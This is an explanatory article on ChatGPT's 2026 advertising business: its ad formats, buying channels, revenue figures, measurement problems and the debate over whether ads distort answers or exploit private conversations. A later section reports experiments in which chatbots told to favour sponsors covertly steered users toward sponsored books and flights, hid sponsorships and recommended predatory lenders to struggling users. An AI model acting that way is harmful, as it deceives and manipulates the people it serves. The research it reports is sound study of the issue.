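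At least one outside company offers advertisers more than this. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, reported in October that StackAdapt, an ad-buying platform, lets advertisers show more ads on internet-connected televisions and websites to people who have seen an ad in ChatGPT. This requires matching a view in ChatGPT with a person or device elsewhere. Rijo found no explanation of how or where the matching happens, and it is hard to reconcile with a system in which advertisers receive only totals.

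Purchase data travels in the other direction, from the advertiser to OpenAI. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) described two tools for this:

- The **OpenAI Pixel** is a piece of code that a company puts on its website. When the parent completes a booking, the code reports it to OpenAI from the parent's browser. Pixels usually connect a sale with an ad through an identifier in the link, which the website saves in a cookie and sends back with the report.
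- The **Conversions API** sends the report from the company's own server. It can work when a browser blocks the pixel, and it can include sales that finish somewhere else, such as over the phone.

Both can also report events such as a sign-up or a request for more information. Companies that already keep this data in other software can connect it directly. According to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline*, the data company LiveRamp, which joined on 10 June, was the first outside route for server reports. Hightouch and Tealium have since added connections. When an event fails to go through, OpenAI's software shows the advertiser which field caused the error and how to fix it.

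Besides counting sales, the reports can help determine where ads appear. An advertiser can ask OpenAI to aim for bookings while still paying by the click. The system then uses reported bookings to judge where an ad is likely to produce another, so one customer's booking can affect which ads other people see. But a report shows only that a booking followed an ad, and the customer might have booked anyway.

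### How the formats changed

The Keyword described the first ads as a headline, a short line of text, an image and a link. In May, according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*, OpenAI began testing a larger image and an optional button with a label such as "book now". A portrait version could show three or four products side by side, and by August OpenAI was testing a carousel of several products in a single ad. The parent might then compare three apartments without leaving the chat.

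OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents. After clicking an ad, a user can chat with a business's sponsored AI agent. The apartment company's agent could answer questions about cribs and stairs. The user would then need to distinguish ChatGPT from the agent, since only the agent represents a seller.

The biggest change in where ads appear came on 5 October, when OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format shown while ChatGPT generates an image. If the parent asks for an illustrated map of the week's plans, they might see a picture of a sunny apartment while they wait. OpenAI planned to begin testing the format with a first group of US advertisers later that month, and Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, reported on 10 November that it seemed to be live.

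Image generation had no ads in the spring. The new format also changes the original layout by placing the ad before the result instead of below it. OpenAI labels the ad and keeps it separate from the image the user asked for, but the label matters more when both are pictures. Choosing image generation makes commercial sense because adults on the free plan lose that tool if they turn ads off, so OpenAI can show ads to those who still have it.

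OpenAI has also taken more control over what ads look like. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported on 21 October that the company's software could change headlines, resize images, adjust links and translate text to make an ad more relevant. MediaPost expected this to make some advertisers uneasy. A separate model already writes the introduction, so much of an ad's text may now come from OpenAI's software.

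### How companies buy the ads

At first OpenAI sold ads directly to a small group of advertisers, who paid per thousand views. It then brought in the large advertising agencies Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, along with technology companies such as Adobe and Criteo. On 5 May it opened a test version of Ads Manager, a website where a business can set a budget and bids, upload ads and follow the results without a salesperson. OpenAI also introduced bidding per click that day.

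Shopify and the marketing software company HubSpot have since added ChatGPT ads to the programs their customers already use. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first*, reported in September that selected American advertisers could extend their Amazon campaigns into ChatGPT. One of the first was Delta Vacations, the kind of business that would want to reach the Chicago parent.

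In November OpenAI added Magnite and PubMatic, which connect advertisers with websites that have ad space to sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cited three people familiar with the deals, and the purpose it described suggests that OpenAI had more ad space than ads.

On an ordinary website, platforms like Magnite and PubMatic often run the ad auction. The website sends out details of the page and the visitor, and outside buyers decide what that view is worth to them. Outside buyers decide much less in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026) reported that advertisers set spending limits and bids and upload ads through either platform, while OpenAI chooses which ads appear and where.

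OpenAI has to match ads to conversations itself because it doesn't share the conversations with advertisers. In an interview for AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI executive said, "They're bringing the budgets and we control the decisioning." The apartment company could enter its $3 bid in Ads Manager or in PubMatic's software, and either way OpenAI's system would decide whether the parent saw the ad.

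## What the ads earn and whether they work for advertisers

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, from a small US test in February 2026 to a revenue pace of $3 billion a year in early December, but it will almost certainly miss OpenAI's target for the year. There is little good evidence yet on how many extra sales the ads bring to advertisers.

### Ten months of growth

OpenAI released its first revenue figure for the ads on 26 March, about six weeks after the test began. A spokesperson told Reuters that ads had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, a little over $8 million a month, and that more than 600 companies were advertising (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*). The same day, OpenAI named David Dugan, a former Meta advertising executive, to lead its ad sales (PPC Land, 2026).

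Much of the early expansion of ChatGPT ads relied on other companies' customers. In March, the advertising technology firm Criteo gave about 17,000 clients a way to advertise in ChatGPT, and by 5 May more than 1,000 brands were running campaigns through Criteo. That week OpenAI opened its self-service Ads Manager to American businesses, as Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported, and announced tests in five more countries. According to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, advertisers in the US had more options than those elsewhere and could reach logged-out users, whom the original test had excluded.

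On 31 August OpenAI announced that ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, ten times the March figure. Europe contributed little to this growth, because ads launched there only in the last week of August. By then, Emarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* had already reported growth of more than 25% since the start of the month. OpenAI told AdExchanger that the $1 billion excluded the free credits it had given many advertisers (*ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*).

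OpenAI expanded ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries on 21 October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Friar gave the latest revenue figures at an industry event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that ad revenue was running at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November).

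| Date in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Over $100 million | Over 600 | 1 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | About 20,000 | Over 40 |
| 21 October | No figure | Over 100,000 to date | 89 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | No figure | No figure |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | No figure | No figure |

OpenAI's October count of 100,000 advertisers includes every company that has run a ChatGPT ad campaign, even those that have since stopped. The number active at any one time is smaller, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

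The Information put the number of countries in October at 83, but OpenAI's figure of 89 is more likely to be right. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 listed countries on 24 September. The Information started from the same number, and adding 26 countries to it gives 89.

The $3 billion figure is the least certain of the revenue numbers. It could be extrapolated from a month's revenue of $250 million or a single day's revenue of about $8 million, and Friar's reported remarks don't make clear which. Because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, the $2 billion figure is a better guide to an ordinary month until January figures appear.

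### The 2026 target

OpenAI said in April that it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. At the end of August, ads were bringing in about $83 million a month, a run rate of $1 billion a year, and the earlier months had brought in far less. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had booked about $330 million by then. To reach its target, OpenAI would have needed more than $540 million a month for the rest of the year, about six and a half times its August pace.

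Even $330 million may be too high. The total by the end of August was about $245 million if monthly revenue rose by the same amount each month from the March figure to the August one, and closer to $175 million if it rose by the same percentage.

The headline of Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* described OpenAI's $2.5 billion target as "within closer reach". But in an email quoted in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called the speed of growth amazing but thought OpenAI would find it "all but impossible" to reach that target.

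Friar's December figures support Elliott. If the run rate climbed steadily from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion in late November, and was $3 billion from then until New Year, the last four months would bring in about $650 million. Ad revenue for all of 2026 would then be between $800 million and $1 billion, depending on which estimate for the earlier months is right. That is at most 40% of the target.

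Forecasts for 2030 are further apart, with OpenAI projecting $100 billion and Emarketer estimating $5.41 billion, according to AdExchanger. Digiday calculated that to reach $100 billion, ad revenue would have to more than triple every year, passing $3.2 billion in 2027. If the December pace lasts, OpenAI is ahead of that schedule and already more than halfway to Emarketer's estimate, which would then look too low. But tripling gets harder as a business grows, and $100 billion would be about a third of what Google earned from ads in 2025.

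Google's ad revenue that year was about $295 billion, according to the annual results of its parent company, Alphabet, which works out to roughly $1 billion every 30 hours. That total includes YouTube ads and ads Google places on other companies' websites, so ChatGPT competes with only part of it. Ads were also a small part of OpenAI's business, since its total annualized revenue was $50 billion in October, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

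### About a dollar per user

ChatGPT had a little over a billion weekly users in late August, so ad revenue of $1 billion a year came to roughly $1 per user. At the December pace, with 1.2 billion weekly users, ad revenue per user rises to $2.50 a year. By comparison, a Go subscriber in the US pays $96 a year.

In 2025, each free user cost OpenAI about $6. Ads at the August pace would cover a sixth of that, and ads at the December pace about two-fifths. The cost of each answer has fallen since then, but OpenAI has also allowed free users many more messages.

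These averages include people who saw no ads and users who weren't shopping. Colin Fleming, a marketing chief at OpenAI, said in August that 20% of weekly users showed "commercial intent", Emarketer reported. If those users generated all the ad revenue, each brought in about $5 a year.

At $25 per thousand views, a price some advertisers paid in the spring, $1 a year per user amounts to only 40 views, less than one a week. OpenAI could earn more by showing more ads, but its November deals with Magnite and PubMatic suggest that it already had more ad space than it could sell. To fill that space, it needs more advertisers or more spending from existing ones, and both depend on the results advertisers get for their money.

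### Falling prices

At launch, advertisers had to commit at least $250,000 and paid $60 per thousand views (CPM). By April the minimum was $50,000 and the CPM had dropped to as little as $25, according to PPC Land. The minimum therefore bought about four million views at launch and up to two million in April.

OpenAI also let advertisers pay only when someone clicked, at first for about $3 to $5 per click. The Keyword reported a click-through rate of 0.91% in the spring, or about nine clicks per thousand views. At that rate, the launch CPM was equivalent to $6.60 per click and the lower April CPM to $2.75.

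So paying by the click wasn't necessarily cheaper, but it moved the risk of an ignored ad from the advertiser to OpenAI. If everyone ignores the ad, an advertiser paying a CPM loses money, but with a CPC, OpenAI has used the space and earned nothing. By the end of August, most campaigns either paid by the click or were set to aim for a result such as a purchase.

Average spending per advertiser also fell sharply, from about $167,000 a year based on the March figures to $50,000 based on the August figures. Many companies must therefore have been spending less than the April minimum, so it can't still have applied to everyone. OpenAI said that small and medium-sized businesses had become a "material share" of the business since Ads Manager opened.

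Because prices fell, OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly than the number of ads it showed. If the drop from $60 to $25 was typical, a tenfold rise in revenue required about 24 times as many views. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* still described price cuts as part of the push for advertisers. A seller with unused ad space would be expected to cut prices, but the cuts also suggest that many buyers did not think the ads were worth the original price.

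### What advertisers saw

Some early advertisers couldn't tell whether their ads were working because a fault in the ad manager hid campaign results, The Keyword reported, citing the trade magazine Ad Age. One large company spent only 3% of a $250,000 budget over several weeks because it couldn't measure the results.

The complaints in August were about results. Peter Jaffray of Choice OMG, a marketing agency in Edmonton, told MediaPost that the ads in a small campaign in Ontario and Alberta were inexpensive and drew clicks from real people, but none of those people became an interested buyer. The click-through rate was about 0.6%, compared with the 2% he would generally expect from search ads.

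The lack of buyers is weaker evidence than the low click-through rate, because zero sales means little unless a campaign is fairly large. If 2% of people who click normally buy, a campaign with 100 clicks would still get no buyers about 13% of the time.

Evan Engler, who buys search ads at the agency Common Thread Collective, reported the opposite. After Engler switched on Max Results, an automatic bidding option, ChatGPT ads had a higher click-through rate than the agency's ads on Google and Meta. For one client, the first day brought over 50% more clicks and a 108% higher click-through rate, with CPM (the price per thousand views) down 17% and CPC (the price per click) 19% below its usual level. Those figures can't all be measured against the same baseline, because a 17% lower CPM and a 108% higher click-through rate would reduce CPC by about 60%. Engler also warned that spending on ChatGPT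 was too different from spending on Google and Meta for a direct comparison.

Even if all of Engler's figures are right, they cover only clicks and prices, not sales. Jaffray publicly asked Engler whether the ads were also producing sales, and got no public reply.

Other buyers were interested but cautious. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker told AdExchanger that ads in conversations had been bringing brands incremental sales, and that many clients saw value in starting early. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a measurement company that also advertises on ChatGPT, called the platform "very rudimentary" because it offered little sales tracking and few ways to choose an audience. Victor Batista of the agency Jellyfish wanted data on competitors, which advertisers use to judge whether their own results are good. Those interviews date from around the start of September, and OpenAI has since added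 measurement tools.

### The results OpenAI published

In October OpenAI published findings from three measurement companies, each about one advertiser. Newsroom America summarized them:

| Advertiser | Who measured it | Finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatchers | DV Rockerbox | Attributed cost of winning a customer was 15.3% below its average for paid search | How many would have joined anyway |
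| Dose, a wellness brand | WorkMagic | Statistically significant increase in purchases, with 67% of the extra ones from new customers | The size of the increase and its cost |
| Portland Leather | Triple Whale | 93% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new | How many bought something |

OpenAI chose these three examples from tens of thousands of advertisers for a post promoting its ads. With that many campaigns, it could find three good results even if the typical one lost money. The measurement companies also have an interest in good results, since they sell their services to advertisers and gain customers if ChatGPT becomes an important place to advertise. The results may be accurate, but they don't show how a typical advertiser does.

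WeightWatchers is the only one of the three with a cost comparison. The result is encouraging because paid search is hard to beat. People who search for a weight-loss program are often ready to join one. But companies usually start on a new ad platform with a small budget, which reaches the easiest customers first. Later customers tend to cost more, so the 15.3% advantage could disappear as spending grows.

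The Portland Leather result is about visitors, and new visitors may leave without buying, as happened to Jaffray. In the Dose result, "statistically significant" means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The increase may still have been small, or not worth what Dose paid.

OpenAI had given two other examples in August without naming the companies. In one, an online seller made three times its ad spending in sales over 28 days. The seller could still have lost money, because a shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods would keep only 90 cents for every $1 it spent on ads. In the other, a technology partner reported that new customers made up more than 80% of the traffic from ads.

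### Attributed sales and incremental sales

Most of these figures depend on attribution, a rule for deciding which ad gets credit for a sale. A common rule credits an ad if the customer clicked it and bought within a set number of days. This doesn't show whether the customer would have bought without the ad, so it can't measure incrementality.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the apartment company that advertised to the Chicago parent spends $10,000, and 100 people click the ad and then book. The attributed cost is $100 a booking. But if 70 of those people had stayed there before and were going to book anyway, the ads caused only 30 bookings, at a cost of about $333 each. If the company earns $200 from a booking, the ads lose money even though the attributed cost makes them look profitable.

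This error may be especially large in ChatGPT. OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT reaches people who are close to a decision, but some of those people have already decided. When an advertiser optimizes for purchases, the system targets users who are likely to buy, not necessarily those an ad would persuade.

Attribution can also give ads too little credit. Jaffray described someone who sees an ad, asks ChatGPT a follow-up question, and three days later searches for the brand by name and buys. A rule that credits the last click would assign that sale to the search engine. Lifesight found that ChatGPT conversations without ads could lead people to visit a brand's website weeks or months later, and ads may have similar delayed effects. The delay matters most when the user isn't shopping yet, such as someone who asks how to structure a résumé and sees an ad for Canva, a design tool.

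A geographic experiment avoids both errors by comparing places instead of tracking people. The apartment company could show its ads in ten American cities and not in ten similar ones. Before the test, each group has 1,000 bookings a month. During the test, the cities with ads have 1,100 and the others have 1,040. About 40 of the 100 extra bookings in the cities with ads would probably have happened anyway, because of the season or the news, so the ads caused about 60. If the campaign cost $12,000, each of those 60 bookings cost about $200.

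The comparison counts every booking, including those made by phone or through a later search, and subtracts the bookings that would have happened anyway. The company only has to know where its customers live and limit its ads to certain places, which ChatGPT's geographic targeting allows. It doesn't need OpenAI to tell it who saw an ad.

Small advertisers will struggle to use the method. If bookings in a group of cities normally vary by 5% from month to month, a campaign that raises them by 2% is hard to detect without a longer test or more cities. A storm or a competitor's sale in one group can distort the result. A result for apartment ads in the spring also may not hold for shoe ads in December.

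In October OpenAI was only starting to "explore" such experiments, with Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. Only the Dose example, of the three OpenAI has published, concerns incremental sales. WorkMagic measured that result, so it may come from such an experiment.

The growth in revenue is also some evidence that the ads work, because companies rarely keep paying for ads they believe have failed. But much of the money so far may have come from companies still testing whether the ads work. Nair said in September that Lifesight needed about six months of data to model how ChatGPT ads affected sales elsewhere, and that the money would stay in "test" budgets until then. The number of companies that had ever advertised grew about fivefold between late August and late October, so most of them had started within those two months. The share of August's advertisers who were still paying in December would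 be better evidence than total revenue, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

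## Whether ads distort answers or exploit private conversations

Critics of ads in ChatGPT have three main worries. Advertisers might influence the answers, and OpenAI might use what people confide in ChatGPT to sell them things. As OpenAI comes to depend on ad revenue, it might also design ChatGPT to keep people chatting or nudge them toward shopping, even if nobody pays for a particular answer. Keeping ads separate from answers addresses only the first worry.

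### The five principles

When OpenAI announced the ads in January, it published five principles for them. Some are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Principle | What OpenAI promised | What would break it | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports OpenAI's mission and wider access to AI | Ad revenue grows while free access gets worse | Roughly, from the limits on the free plan |
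| Answer independence | Ads don't influence answers, and they are always separate and labeled | ChatGPT favors a company because it advertises | Labels are easy to check, but finding a small bias takes a large test |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data | An advertiser gets chats or personal details from OpenAI | Probably only through a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation |
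| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data and find some way to avoid ads | OpenAI removes one of these controls, or ignores it | Yes if a control disappears, no if OpenAI secretly keeps deleted data |
| Long-term value | OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent, and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue | Staff make a change because it lengthens chats or earns more from ads at users' expense | Rarely, without internal documents |

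The first principle is almost impossible to break, because OpenAI can say that any ad revenue helps pay for more AI. Free users got unlimited text messages in August, which fits the principle, but the falling cost of inference could also explain the change.

The privacy principle limits what advertisers receive but barely addresses what OpenAI itself may do with a conversation. OpenAI's software can read a chat, work out what the user wants and pick a matching ad without violating the principle.

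### Do advertisers influence the answers?

In December 2025, before OpenAI had announced any ads, news reports said its staff had discussed giving sponsored content priority in ChatGPT. The podcast Techlore, linking to a report by the technology site BleepingComputer, presented this discussion as a plan under the headline "ChatGPT Ads Will Prioritize Sponsored Content Over Accurate Answers". Companies often reject ideas they discuss, and the ads OpenAI began testing in February appeared below the answer. Still, if the reports are right, someone at OpenAI had at least considered the arrangement that critics fear most.

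Some users already thought they were seeing ads. Gizmodo described a paying subscriber who asked about BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, and got a link to shop at Target. The link wasn't an ad, although Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT users to its online store. The promise of answer independence covers ads but doesn't clearly cover links to a business partner's shop, which can look just as commercial to users.

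OpenAI flatly denies that ads steer ChatGPT's answers. Altman wrote in January that the company would not "accept money" to influence them, The Hacker News (2026) reported. According to an OpenAI help page, advertisers cannot shape or rank what ChatGPT writes. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compared the ad formats of several AI products, found no publicly documented commercial system that openly auctions space inside generated text.

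NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* pointed out that people without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked an answer to favor a product. Outsiders can still measure whether ChatGPT names a company more often after it starts advertising, even if they can't establish why. Suppose ChatGPT names a certain mattress company in 10% of its answers about mattresses. Researchers could ask the same questions before and after the company starts advertising, and track a similar company that doesn't advertise to account for other changes. They would need at least 3,800 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%.

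A test of that size is feasible. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts through ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the answer also cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. The low figure is mildly reassuring, but only the before-and-after comparison would show whether those companies were cited more often after they paid for ads.

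The most detailed academic audit so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. They used 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were "clearly separated" from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, which supports the part of OpenAI's promise that is visible on screen.

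### What happens when the model does the selling

Several experiments have tested putting ads inside a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. In the best of them, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked one book from a catalog of about 5,500, believing they would receive it. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

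Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2. The detection column below shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
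| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference when the chatbot described the books neutrally, but telling it to persuade had a very large effect. Labels barely helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance.

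The chatbots steered people more by making the other books sound worse than by praising the sponsored ones. They added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more. Salvi and colleagues didn't control which tactics the models used, so this link may not be causal.

The experiment also gives some evidence on trust. Participants could swap their book for $1, and roughly a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had tried to persuade them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group, but barely changed among people who had used the search page. People reacted worse to learning about promotion in a chat than in a search, even when the chatbot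 hadn't tried to persuade them, although most who had kept their book still kept it. These were cheap books chosen in a single session, and people might be more careful with larger decisions, such as choosing a mortgage.

ChatGPT's ads most resemble the experiment's neutral chatbot condition. They should influence users less than that condition did, because the experiment put sponsored books among the chatbot's own recommendations. The results therefore support OpenAI's design, but they also suggest that a label would do little to protect users if OpenAI ever let the model promote products.

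That matters for the Sponsored Agents OpenAI began testing in the fall, which work for the seller, much like the labeled, persuasive chatbot in the experiment. That chatbot was both adviser and salesperson, while a Sponsored Agent is separate from ChatGPT. That separation may help users, and OpenAI could test whether people keep the two apart in practice.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily 23 models favor a sponsor. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that suggested favoring certain airlines but didn't require it, and had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time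 to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer.

When a user had already chosen an airline and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative, it did not disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time. When a predatory lender was a sponsor and the user's request was relevant, the model recommended the lender in 71% of trials. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship from real customers could break US rules on deceptive practices, which cover rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

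Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials. Asking for a neutral comparison table first cut recommendations of expensive sponsored flights from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI ones.

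Small technical choices can change such results a lot. Maier and colleagues at first measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because the model grading the answers ran out of room to give a verdict. The models in both studies are also older than OpenAI's current ones. Still, the studies show that breaking answer independence wouldn't take new technology. A few sentences of hidden instructions were enough, and nobody outside the company would see them.

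Placement matters to users too. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same short ad at four points in each of 258 chatbot answers, sometimes with a label, and collected 18,576 human judgments comparing the versions. People tended to like an ad less when it was easier to notice. When the ad was labeled, their preference shifted toward placing it at the end of the answer, where ChatGPT's first ads appeared. OpenAI's October image format puts the ad first instead. Every version contained an ad, so the study can't show whether people would trust an answer more without one.

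### What people confide in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig made the best-known case against using private conversations to sell ads. Hitzig, an economist and poet, spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and resigned the day the ad test began (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). She explained her reasons in a *New York Times* essay two days later.

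Hitzig objects to ads in ChatGPT because of what OpenAI knows about its users. People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what her essay called "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarized the danger as manipulation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she doesn't object to advertising in general and accepts that AI is expensive to run.

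Private conversations could be exploited even if advertisers never see them. Someone might tell ChatGPT over several weeks that they feel lonely and spend money when they are upset. If OpenAI's system learned that such people respond to certain ads late at night, it could exploit that weakness while sending the advertiser only a count of clicks. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but the privacy principle wouldn't forbid it, and a system optimized for purchases could learn the pattern without anyone intending it.

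OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive conversations and lets users turn off personalization. Its February post also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. These are real protections, and the exclusions go further than the five principles require. But the principles leave open whether something a user said in a sensitive chat can affect the ads in a later chat about something harmless.

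The exclusions also depend on software recognizing sensitive subjects, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted that a model could do this reliably across billions of personal questions. OpenAI had said ads would not appear near politics, but SE Ranking found them on prompts it classed as "News & Politics", as well as on "Relationships" prompts. The finding gives some reason for concern, but it doesn't prove a breach because "News & Politics" also includes ordinary news. More than half of the ads in those two categories had nothing to do with the prompt, compared with about one in seven across all categories. An irrelevant ad at least doesn't exploit what the user has just said.

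The academic audit found that accounts simulating people from lower-income neighborhoods were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account from a neighborhood $50,000 richer would have odds about 64% lower. Communicate Online listed possible causes, including differences in the simulated conversations and in advertisers' targeting. The audit doesn't show that OpenAI set out to target poorer people. OpenAI could look for the cause in its own records, which outsiders can't see.

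Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised similar concerns early on. On 22 January, he wrote to the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to ask how they would protect users if they put ads in chatbots, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). In his letter to Altman, he warned that ads could deceive people, "play upon their emotional connection with the chatbot" and undermine their privacy. He also complained that the announcement came only weeks after OpenAI had denied testing ads.

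### Slow pressure on the company

Ads could change OpenAI for the worse even if it keeps every answer independent and every chat private. Anthropic made this argument on 4 February in *Claude is a space to think*, where it promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It argued that even ads shown separately in the chat window reward a company for keeping people in conversation longer and bringing them back more often, though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

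Anthropic gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. It said an assistant without ads would explore the likely causes, while one that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argued that advertising tends to spread once a company builds it into revenue targets, even if the boundaries were clear at the start.

Others have made a similar argument. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by dfewer for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, described the advertiser as a second customer, "the one with the real money". *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, on Schneier on Security, said AI companies were following social media in making money from people's attention. Hitzig explicitly drew the comparison with Facebook.

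Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. It earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so giving up ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. It also used the promise in its Super Bowl commercials. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* quoted their tagline: "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic's promise isn't permanent either. The company acknowledged that its choice had tradeoffs and said it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

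Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest. They showed advisers breaking into sales pitches mid-conversation, which he said OpenAI would never do, partly because its users would reject it. His reply addresses the charge that advertisers will buy the answers, but not Anthropic's argument about separate ads, which is harder for OpenAI to rebut.

OpenAI's reply to that argument is its fifth principle, the promise not to optimize for time spent. It also has a financial argument, that it would be foolish to lose the trust of subscribers and businesses over ads. Ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year in early December, about 6% of the company's annualized revenue in October, and subscribers and businesses bring in most of the rest. This financial argument weakens as the share from ads grows, and OpenAI has projected $100 billion of ad revenue for 2030.

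For now, longer chats may not earn OpenAI much more from ads, because it has had more ad space than it could sell. An extra hour of conversation about philosophy mostly adds unsold space. Conversations that might lead to a purchase are scarcer and more valuable. If ads are already changing ChatGPT, the first sign would probably be more encouragement to shop, such as follow-up questions that lead toward products. Researchers could check for this by comparing ChatGPT's suggestions over time.

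The record since January gives Anthropic's prediction some support:

- In January OpenAI described ads based on the current conversation. By 9 February the system also used past chats and earlier responses to ads.
- The first test was limited to logged-in adults. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reported that ads had spread to people without accounts, at a time when advertisers were complaining that they couldn't spend enough.
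- By August advertisers could upload customer lists and aim for purchases, and OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.
- In October ads moved into image generation.

None of these changes clearly breaks any of the five principles. They matter partly because they show how far the principles let advertising expand. But OpenAI called the February launch a test and said from the start that the formats would evolve, so some expansion was always part of the plan. Letting ads change the answers themselves would matter most, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has done so.

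### Who would lose access without ads

The argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't pay. Altman made this case in January, writing that many people want to use AI heavily without paying for it, The Hacker News reported. A student in a poor country may not be able to afford $8 a month, and a free chatbot with ads could be far more useful to them than a better one they can't afford. Critics who pay for their own AI can easily underrate this benefit.

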